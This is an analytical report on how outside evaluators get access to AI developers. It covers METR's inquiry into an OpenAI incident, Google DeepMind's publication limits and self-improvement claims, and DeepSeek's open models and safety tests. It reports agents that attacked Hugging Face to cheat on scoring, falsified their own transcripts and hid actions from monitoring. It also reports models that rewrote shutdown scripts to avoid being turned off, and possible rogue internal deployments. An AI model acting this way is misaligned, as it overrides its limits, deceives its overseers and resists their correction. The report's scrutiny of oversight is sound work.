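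OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI had limited the inquiry to a single week. The formal period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. That is reasonable for an inquiry into the attack, but less so for one into OpenAI's models. By OpenAI's own account, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July.

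Much of what the agreement excluded therefore concerned OpenAI's own conduct and systems, and a case study has to rely mainly on the company's account of these. The Indian Express describes a 38-page OpenAI report that covers the whole two months of the incident, in less depth than METR covered its part. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI writes that it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

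### Checking that the records were complete

METR could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to ask for data, so OpenAI's staff decided what each request covered and how to fill it. On the first visit, METR started with about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning) that OpenAI had selected, and later received about 200 more. On the last day, it received a complete copy of the main message board the agents had used. In its first draft, METR warned that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how OpenAI had assembled the datasets or what was missing.

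METR used the message board to check whether its transcripts were complete. It drew 100 messages at random and looked for each one in the transcript of the agent that had written it. If the transcripts were complete, nearly every message should have appeared in one. Of the 15 sampled messages that concerned the Hugging Face attack, METR could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them, which suggested that METR had seen roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

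OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search that METR could inspect. METR repeated its test on this larger set. It found exactly where an agent had written the message for 93 of 100 messages, and a likely author in the dataset for six more. It estimated that it now had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The check was weakened by OpenAI having supplied both the transcripts and the messages, but a company trying to hide transcripts would also have needed to remove the matching messages.

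The extra visits also changed the findings. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. It found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, METR would have published without knowing that some of its main evidence was unreliable. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visits, but in early August METR had also offered to go ahead with the incomplete data if it could state the limitations, and OpenAI had at first chosen that faster option.

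### What METR found, and how much AI agents had to do with it

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They mainly aimed to learn how OpenAI's test would be scored so they could cheat on it. They generally recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes expressed ethical hesitation, but this rarely stopped them. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did.

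Some of these findings are more reliable than others because of how METR produced them. A million-token transcript contains perhaps 750,000 words and would take a person more than a working week to read, and many of the transcripts were several times longer. So METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The count of 1,200 agents came from a plain text search that anyone with the transcripts could repeat. The figure of 700 depended on Sol's judgement of which agents had taken part, and the account of their motives depended heavily on the passages Sol selected and summarised.

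Sol made mistakes. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had disguised a harmful change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second Sol agent to review the episode, and that agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents had approved the change. Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous".

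METR could not rule out deliberate deception either, since copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. It noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have caught them. The team also had more output than it could read. METR ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, but had little time to study the results of three, including the one on how agents evaded security checks.

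METR thought a careful human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both judgements are plausible. With a few more weeks on site, people could have checked many more of the summaries behind the conclusions about motive, though they still could not have read everything.

### What OpenAI removed, and what METR changed

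OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases and flagging wording it was unsure about. But the agents wrote in a shorthand that was hard to interpret, and readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals. OpenAI also removed some figures, some details of METR's methods, and information about how it had trained and used the main model.

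According to the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. The later, heavily redacted Anthropic report gave no such assurance. However, METR's questions at Anthropic concerned central aspects of how the company develops its models, while the agreement with OpenAI had ruled out comparable questions in advance. A narrow scope can keep sensitive findings out of a report without any redactions.

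METR sent OpenAI six versions of the report between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI responded with comments or redactions four times. In response, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR wrote in a footnote that it was aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

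METR was unusually candid in saying so. This gives little reason to doubt the report's counts or sequence of events, but the report may understate how alarmed METR was, because OpenAI's comments and METR's wish for future access both probably favoured milder wording. METR marked redactions in the text, but outsiders cannot tell which sentences it softened.

### OpenAI's policy on outside reports

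OpenAI had described its general approach nine months earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It said that it reviews and approves publications from outside assessments for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. It also published extracts from its contracts, which is more than many developers have done. Under one contract, an evaluator must get written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and the evaluator's findings from using it.

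These terms matter less for a model that OpenAI is about to release, because many results stop being confidential at launch. Findings about models that OpenAI never releases could stay confidential for much longer. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was one of these, so METR could hardly have published its report under the standard contract without OpenAI's specific consent.

METR worked under similar terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the incident. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the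 evaluation as robust formal oversight.

That right covered some of the most important parts of the evaluation. METR's own test estimated that Sol could complete tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared privately. OpenAI let METR publish this reassuring conclusion, but nobody can know whether it would have allowed an alarming one.

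METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported some of Sol's misbehaviour, but it could count only incidents that OpenAI had noticed and chosen to share. METR published this assessment on 26 June, weeks after agents had begun using unauthorised message boards in training. That same day, according to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the system that later hosted the main board. METR had cautioned that an ordinary test before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because finding out would require deep access to internal systems.

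METR and Redwood got access of that kind soon afterwards. Each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system in a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, which overlapped with the Hugging Face inquiry. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the vulnerabilities in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive material. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

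In October, while negotiating with prospective embedded evaluators, OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This fairly describes the Hugging Face investigation, but not the pilot review that ran at the same time, or the 2025 contracts and the June evaluation, which required OpenAI's approval.

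So OpenAI seems to have settled the terms case by case. The written policy also doesn't capture all of OpenAI's influence. It covers confidentiality and accuracy, but METR also edited emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. Anyone citing an outside assessment of an OpenAI model should look for the terms of that assessment, though they may not be public, because the published contract extracts treat the terms themselves as confidential.

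### The October dismissals

OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the matter included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Wall Street Journal named the three as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on AI safety and spoken publicly about the risks of AI.

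The researchers disputed OpenAI's explanation in an open letter a week later. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interest. In a thread quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or "work closely with outside safety groups" could be next. The letter said the three had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news report about OpenAI's new model designs.

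OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes at length. The company said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It also said it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but gave no details. OpenAI insisted it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and repeated its commitment to bring in outside assessors.

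The public evidence does not settle which account is right. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi accepts that an employer can have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. An employer with a weak case would also have reason to keep quiet. One commenter quoted there says that all three had been central to METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation. Even if this is true, it does not show why OpenAI dismissed them, but their former colleagues would have noticed it when deciding how openly to talk to the next group of evaluators.

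### How fear can narrow an interview

METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during the Hugging Face investigation and described many of them as forthcoming. Some of the most useful information they gave went beyond the agreed questions. Several told METR that the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why the models accepted one another's requests so readily. METR could report this suggestion but could not investigate it, because it was out of scope.

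A frightened employee would probably still answer a direct question truthfully, but remarks like these are easier to leave out, because nobody has asked for them and the employee may not know whether sharing them is allowed. The evaluators would not notice the omission. They could still report nine interviews with cooperative staff, and the transcripts would show what the agents did, but the report might lack a likely explanation of why.

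Employees' fear of talking can also limit the documents that evaluators see. METR could not search for data itself and had to request it, so it could only ask for records it knew about. Evaluators often learn from staff that a log exists or that a dataset leaves something out. The employees with the most worrying information may also have the most to lose by talking, so their silence would tend to make a company look safer than it is.

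METR conducted all its interviews for the Hugging Face report before the dismissals, so they don't show how freely OpenAI's staff would speak now. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi, argued that embedded evaluation depends on safety researchers having clear lines of trust with both executives and evaluators. Written rules would help build that trust, particularly if they let staff speak to evaluators without a manager present and without first working out whether each fact is confidential.

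## Google DeepMind: papers held back and progress claims outsiders cannot check

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory and the developer of the Gemini models, has a long tradition of open research. Outsiders can study its many scientific papers, safety reports, blog posts and interviews with executives. But Google decides what goes into nearly all of them, and analysts have little like METR's OpenAI investigation to compare them with.

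### Tighter rules on papers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals and had to wait six months before releasing certain papers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that the delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. It also quotes a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models, including those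 of Google's rivals, use it.

The approvals matter more than the six-month delay, because a paper that fails to get them may never appear. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the laboratory had held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Concern for reputation explains holding back the work on Google's models better than trade secrecy does, because a rival learns no method from reading that Gemini did badly on a test. All four outlets were summarising the same Financial Times story, so their agreement doesn't make it more reliable.

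The laboratory may also have lost staff because of the rules. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers work. Google DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly twelve. Zeki's researchers suggested that the stricter rules had weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. The company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but a quarter of those who left went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Anthropic also keeps its most valuable methods to itself, so freedom to publish was probably not their main reason for going there.

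### What a count of papers would miss

Analysts sometimes judge a lab's priorities by the subjects of its papers. This method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it assumes that the lab publishes about the same fraction of its work in every field.

Suppose a laboratory finishes 100 papers a year, of which 50 are on generative AI, 30 on scientific applications and 20 on safety. If it publishes everything, safety makes up 20 percent of its papers. The next year its researchers do the same work, but internal reviewers block 40 of the generative AI papers. The laboratory now publishes 60 papers, and a third of them are on safety. A study that relied on these shares would wrongly report a strong shift towards safety research.

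A delay has only a temporary effect. If reviewers approve all 50 generative AI papers but hold each one for six months, only about 25 come out in the first year, and safety's share rises to about 27 percent. In the second year the number returns to 50 and the share falls back to 20 percent. So a study that compared the years just before and just after the rule would find this shift, but one that started a year later would miss it.

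The number of safety papers stays at 20 in both cases, so it is a better guide than their share. But even this number would mislead if reviewers also blocked safety papers with unflattering results, which are the kind the scientists described. To measure the effect of the rules, an analyst would therefore need to know how many papers researchers submitted for approval in each field and how many the reviewers refused or delayed, as well as how many Google DeepMind published each year.

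### From a missing safety report to 217 pages

Google's safety reporting has varied too. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the best existing one. For Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report.

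The longer report gives outsiders much more to work with, but some of it is hard to use. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi complains that some scores came with no way to tell what they meant. The report also switches between two older Gemini models when making comparisons, so that Argon always wins. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An analyst can correct for the switching only where Google gives the scores of both older models.

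### No significant acceleration in October

The same document contains Google's most detailed public account of whether AI is speeding up its research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as its first finding. The figures behind this finding appear in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

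Google DeepMind combined 92 tests into an internal index of its models' capabilities. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the company could not rule out chance. This does not show that the pace stayed the same, because with only about half a year of data after that date, a real speed-up of 30 percent could easily fail to reach significance. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to AI speeding up the work.

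The other evidence was a survey of 12 senior staff and some figures on coding. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. Agents handled 11.9 percent of code changes on their own in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. People were still involved in the rest, and they remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why training had gone wrong.

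Google co-founder Sergey Brin sounded more excited that same week. In a discussion of Argon, he said the company was starting on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors.

### Self-improvement as a major factor in November

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, went further in a Financial Times interview published on 29 November. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that he said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the models' capabilities. According to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he oversees Gemini, so he was well placed to know.

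This need not contradict the October finding. Suppose a laboratory's models improve by 10 points in a year when people do all the research. The next year, good ideas are harder to find and people alone would manage only 7 points, but AI agents add 3. The models again improve by 10 points, so the laboratory can truthfully report no acceleration. Its chief can also truthfully call AI a major factor, because progress would have slowed by 30 percent without it.

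Another possibility is that the agents became much more useful after October. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon, one of the models Kavukcuoglu was discussing, on 18 November. But according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, Kavukcuoglu said there had been no great sudden change, and that the improvements came largely from investments and bets made six or seven months earlier. That was April or May, near the start of the period in which Google DeepMind had found no significant acceleration.

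The two accounts are hardest to reconcile on Argon. In October the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to investment and computing power. Xataka reports that Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement, among other causes, for the jump in all four Gemini 4 models, including Argon. But Xataka was paraphrasing him, and he may not have had Argon particularly in mind.

Part of the trouble is that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who spoke to the research company Gladstone AI in October expected it to begin in earnest within three to twelve months, so they evidently meant more than the help Gemini was already giving. At the other extreme is Google's AlphaEvolve agent, which in 2025 made one key component of Gemini 23 percent faster. If that component took up a tenth of the running time, Gemini as a whole would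 run only about 2 percent faster. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, found a similar split among observers of AI research. Some see the growing use of AI as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

Each statement also suited its audience. A finding of acceleration in a safety report would have raised awkward questions about Google's own risk thresholds. The interview came when Google's parent, Alphabet, had to defend its plan to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026. Xataka notes that Alphabet had recently lost half a trillion dollars in market value in a single day because investors were worried about the plan.

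For the months up to October, the safety report deserves more weight because it gives numbers that critics can dispute. But those numbers support a finding of "no clear evidence either way" better than a finding of no acceleration.

### The data that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be the index scores of all Google's recent models, including unreleased ones, with dates and margins of error. The public has the two growth rates up to Argon, and the interview added nothing to them. As unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out, Kavukcuoglu disclosed neither the size of the self-improvement effect nor the full training process. Newer scores would show whether the pace had picked up, but they would not explain the cause.

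To find the cause, an analyst would need to know how much computing power the laboratory used for experiments each month. If that amount doubled over the summer, the increase might explain the gains without any help from AI. Alphabet's $205 billion figure is public, but it covers infrastructure and related projects across the whole company, so an analyst can't use it to work out the laboratory's monthly use.

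The best test of AI's contribution would be a trial like METR's with software developers, but using research tasks. The public evidence is much weaker. The survey of 12 senior staff records their opinions, and the laboratory chose whom to ask. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that staff had completed one complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls such time comparisons "pretty impossible to fact-check". Even if the figure is accurate, the example may not be typical, because Pichai presumably didn't choose it at random.

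Google could publish the results of all three without revealing how it trains its models or any other method a rival could copy. Rivals would learn something about its pace and spending.

Outsiders have had similar trouble with a demonstration in which Google's agents built a simple operating system. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that Google's write-up did not mention any dry runs and left unclear how many attempts the agents had needed and whether people had stepped in during the final run. One success in twenty attempts is much less impressive than one in one. Google acknowledged that students often build such systems, that code for them is easy to find online, and that the agents might have reproduced some of it, but it reported no check for copying. Outsiders could check for themselves if they had the finished code and the agents' logs.

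Analysts can't use other developers' figures as a benchmark either. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) complain that companies' disclosures of how much research they delegate to AI are voluntary and sporadic, and that each company uses its own measures. Anthropic says Claude leads 26 percent of its AI research and development work. OpenAI counts 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Google's 11.9 percent refers to code changes. These figures could describe companies at the same stage or at very different ones.

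### Testers without names

Google often mentions outside testers in its safety documents without naming them. Google DeepMind gives independent external testing its own heading in the Argon report's chapters on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Readers who don't know who ran a test can't judge the testers' expertise or find their other publications. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and to observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Outsiders couldn't check whether an anonymous tester had done either. A named tester can also object in public if a developer misdescribes its results.

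A developer can have decent reasons for leaving out some names. A small group that works on biological weapons may not want the attention, and a government body may have its own rules about being named. But the developer could still say how long the unnamed group had, what kind of access it got and whether it approved the description of its findings.

Google has named its partners at least once. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with the auditing organisation AVERI and prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. Google did not want to hand over the model's weights, and MLCommons did not want to show its prompts to developers, who could train future models on them. The team therefore ran the test in a sealed environment on Google's cloud, using hardware that encrypts the computer's memory and provides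 proof of which software is running. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. The experiment shows that a developer can submit a closed model to a secret test without giving away the weights. But it was a black-box test, so it would not have helped anyone understand how fast Google's research was moving.

### METR's four-company pilot

Google gave METR deeper access in early 2026, as did Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and read their raw reasoning. This gave METR grey-box access to unreleased models, which it did not have in its later study of Anthropic alone. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

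METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some reports for approval.

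The companies still had considerable influence over the evidence. They could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned these changes only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that it had been slow to contest redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It had also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

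Any company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information. Readers know that the four named companies stayed, but a fifth could have joined and left after seeing its private report. Even a company that stayed had some leverage before it approved, because METR knew it could leave.

These terms limit what a case study of Google can take from the pilot. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That conclusion covers the four companies together, and METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them, so an analyst can't infer that Google's agents were as capable as Anthropic's or that Google's monitoring was as good. Facts that METR attributes to one company by name are safer to use. For instance, an appendix contains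 information Anthropic shared and the results of METR's test of Anthropic's monitors.

The pilot can't show whether Google sped up either. METR collected information about the pace of progress, but the assessment ended on 16 March, two weeks before the starting date Google DeepMind used to measure its possible acceleration. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. That exercise would cover the right months, but outsiders would see Google's pace only if Google took part and let METR publish the company's figures under Google's name.

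## DeepSeek and other Chinese developers: published models, little-known organisations

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, publishes the weights of its main models for anyone to download. It released its V4 series in April 2026 under the MIT License, which lets people copy, change and sell the models with almost no conditions. Yet outsiders know less about DeepSeek as an organisation than about Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which keep the weights of their leading models private.

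Outsiders can have access to a model without having access to its developer, because publishing weights takes one decision, while access to staff, records and internal systems depends on the developer's continuing consent. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer can't take them back or influence what testers write. The weights are the end product of training and contain no record of failed experiments or arguments among the staff.

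### What open weights allow

Any group with enough hardware can run DeepSeek V4, inspect its internals and retrain it, with no time limit and without signing an agreement. Outside evaluators rarely, if ever, get such white-box access to closed models.

Hardware is still an obstacle. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Even at four bits each, these would fill about 800 gigabytes, far more than a single top-end chip can hold, and retraining needs several times as much memory. Many university groups will be limited to the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

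The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could afford to rent chips and run V4-Pro itself. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick those on which DeepSeek did badly, and it kept two of them free of questions the model might have seen in training. It also repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result, which suggests it had set the model up correctly.

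V4-Pro came close to the best US models in mathematics. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI combined the nine benchmarks into a scale on which each 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore have about a 75 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93 percent chance.

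CAISI concluded that V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It contrasted this with DeepSeek's own results, which made the model look about as capable as US models released two months earlier. But in its report, DeepSeek estimated from V4-Pro's reasoning results that the model trailed the leaders by three to six months, a larger gap than CAISI's comparison implies.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. It cites an independent index in which the gap between US and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant, while CAISI's chart shows it widening. Because V4-Pro's weights are open, a sceptic can rerun the model on every public benchmark CAISI used. But some of DeepSeek's weakest results came from tests that CAISI can't publish without spoiling them, so readers have to trust CAISI on those.

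### An evaluation DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek also commissioned an outside safety evaluation of a later version of V4-Pro, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety and governance organisation. Concordia AI agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. On paper, this gave Concordia AI more freedom to publish than METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI. But the assessment's conclusions rest on black-box tests through DeepSeek's API, the connection that lets other software send requests to the model.

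The evaluators tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks and whether it posed risks involving biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They ran it with and without additional guardrails, tried to break its safeguards, and compared it with its predecessor and three rival models. They also read the test logs for signs that the model was refusing tasks, cheating or noticing that it was being tested.

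The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safeguards were weaker, and determined attempts to get around them cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 of those points, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run it without guardrails.

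Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 12 percent with guardrails. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, found similar behaviour in V4.1 Flash, which it tested without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after a warning, but in 2 percent when the testers told it to allow shutdown.

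Both groups cautioned that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested, so these rates may not apply to normal use. Researchers with a model's weights could investigate by looking for the internal activity that accompanies this recognition, suppressing it and rerunning the test.

### What the weights leave out

DeepSeek's technical papers fill some of the gaps, and few closed developers publish anything so useful to a rival. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the model's design in detail and reports notable instability during training. It presents two methods that fixed the problem and says the company doesn't fully understand why they work.

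The papers give much less detail about data. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other text but, as The Decoder notes, names no specific datasets or licence sources. The model card from DeepSeek (2026) divides the main training data into "public" and "licensed" and adds that a small part of the later training may draw on what users type. An analyst can sometimes prove that a model has memorised a particular book by getting it to reproduce passages, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the book was absent from the training data.

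Sources disagree even about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei processors. The Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says that the company used Nvidia chips, while the technology site Gizchina says it did not disclose which chips it used. Huawei had announced that its hardware would support V4, and a reporter could easily have confused running a model with training it. A case study should leave the question open, which is politically sensitive because the United States restricts exports of Nvidia's best chips to China.

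Outsiders know least about the organisation. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026) describes a Chinese newspaper's analysis of the V4 paper's author list, which has nearly 300 names. DeepSeek had marked ten of them as having left. The list doesn't show why they left, how many people work on safety or who decides when a model is ready. Open weights don't reveal internal deployment either. DeepSeek could have been using a stronger model in its own research for months, as Anthropic did, and nobody could tell from V4's weights.

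### The $5.576 million training run

DeepSeek's best-known disclosure is the cost of training V3, the predecessor of V4, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put at $5.576 million. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get this figure. The report says the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The rental price was also notional, since DeepSeek describes the chips as part of its own cluster.

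Many people still took the figure as the cost of catching up with US developers. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart and technology shares fell sharply. Nvidia and Broadcom together lost $800 billion in market value in one day, according to NBC New York. Fortune (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, objected that DeepSeek seemed to have reported the cost of only the final training round. DeepSeek had said so itself, and NBC New York reported the caveat, but it spread less widely than the figure.

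The chip hours DeepSeek reported are plausible given V3's published design, and the mistake was in how people used them. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the 2.664 million chip hours of the main training stage, that is about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 23 percent of the chip's top speed at the 8-bit precision DeepSeek used. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that companies usually achieve 15 to 35 percent.

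Denain and Wu's estimates also suggest how much such a figure leaves out. They estimate that final training runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. Their estimates were 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before selling shares. If V3's training run was a similar share of what DeepSeek spent on developing it, the total would be between $25 million and $58 million. This is only an illustration, because outsiders don't know DeepSeek's share and the three estimates have wide margins of error.

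Critics sometimes cite the research firm SemiAnalysis's much larger estimate that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. But DeepSeek shared those servers with High-Flyer, the trading firm that owns it, and used them for both research and serving customers. Comparing that total with the $5.576 million is as misleading as the original mistake, because the larger figure is the price of equipment that lasts for years, while the smaller is the notional rent for using a small part of it for two months.

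### What Chinese regulators receive

The Chinese government can demand some of the information that outsiders lack. Since August 2023, interim measures have required companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. When officials inspect a company, it must also explain the source, size and type of its training data. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services, but not their security assessments.

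A second set of filings began on 16 October 2026, when two ministries proposed tighter export controls on 23 AI technologies and introduced interim registration. According to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026), exporters must state the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value. Use through an API or app would not count as an export under the proposed controls on large models. The form, as Exame describes it, mostly covers trade, so even a leaked copy might reveal little about safety testing.

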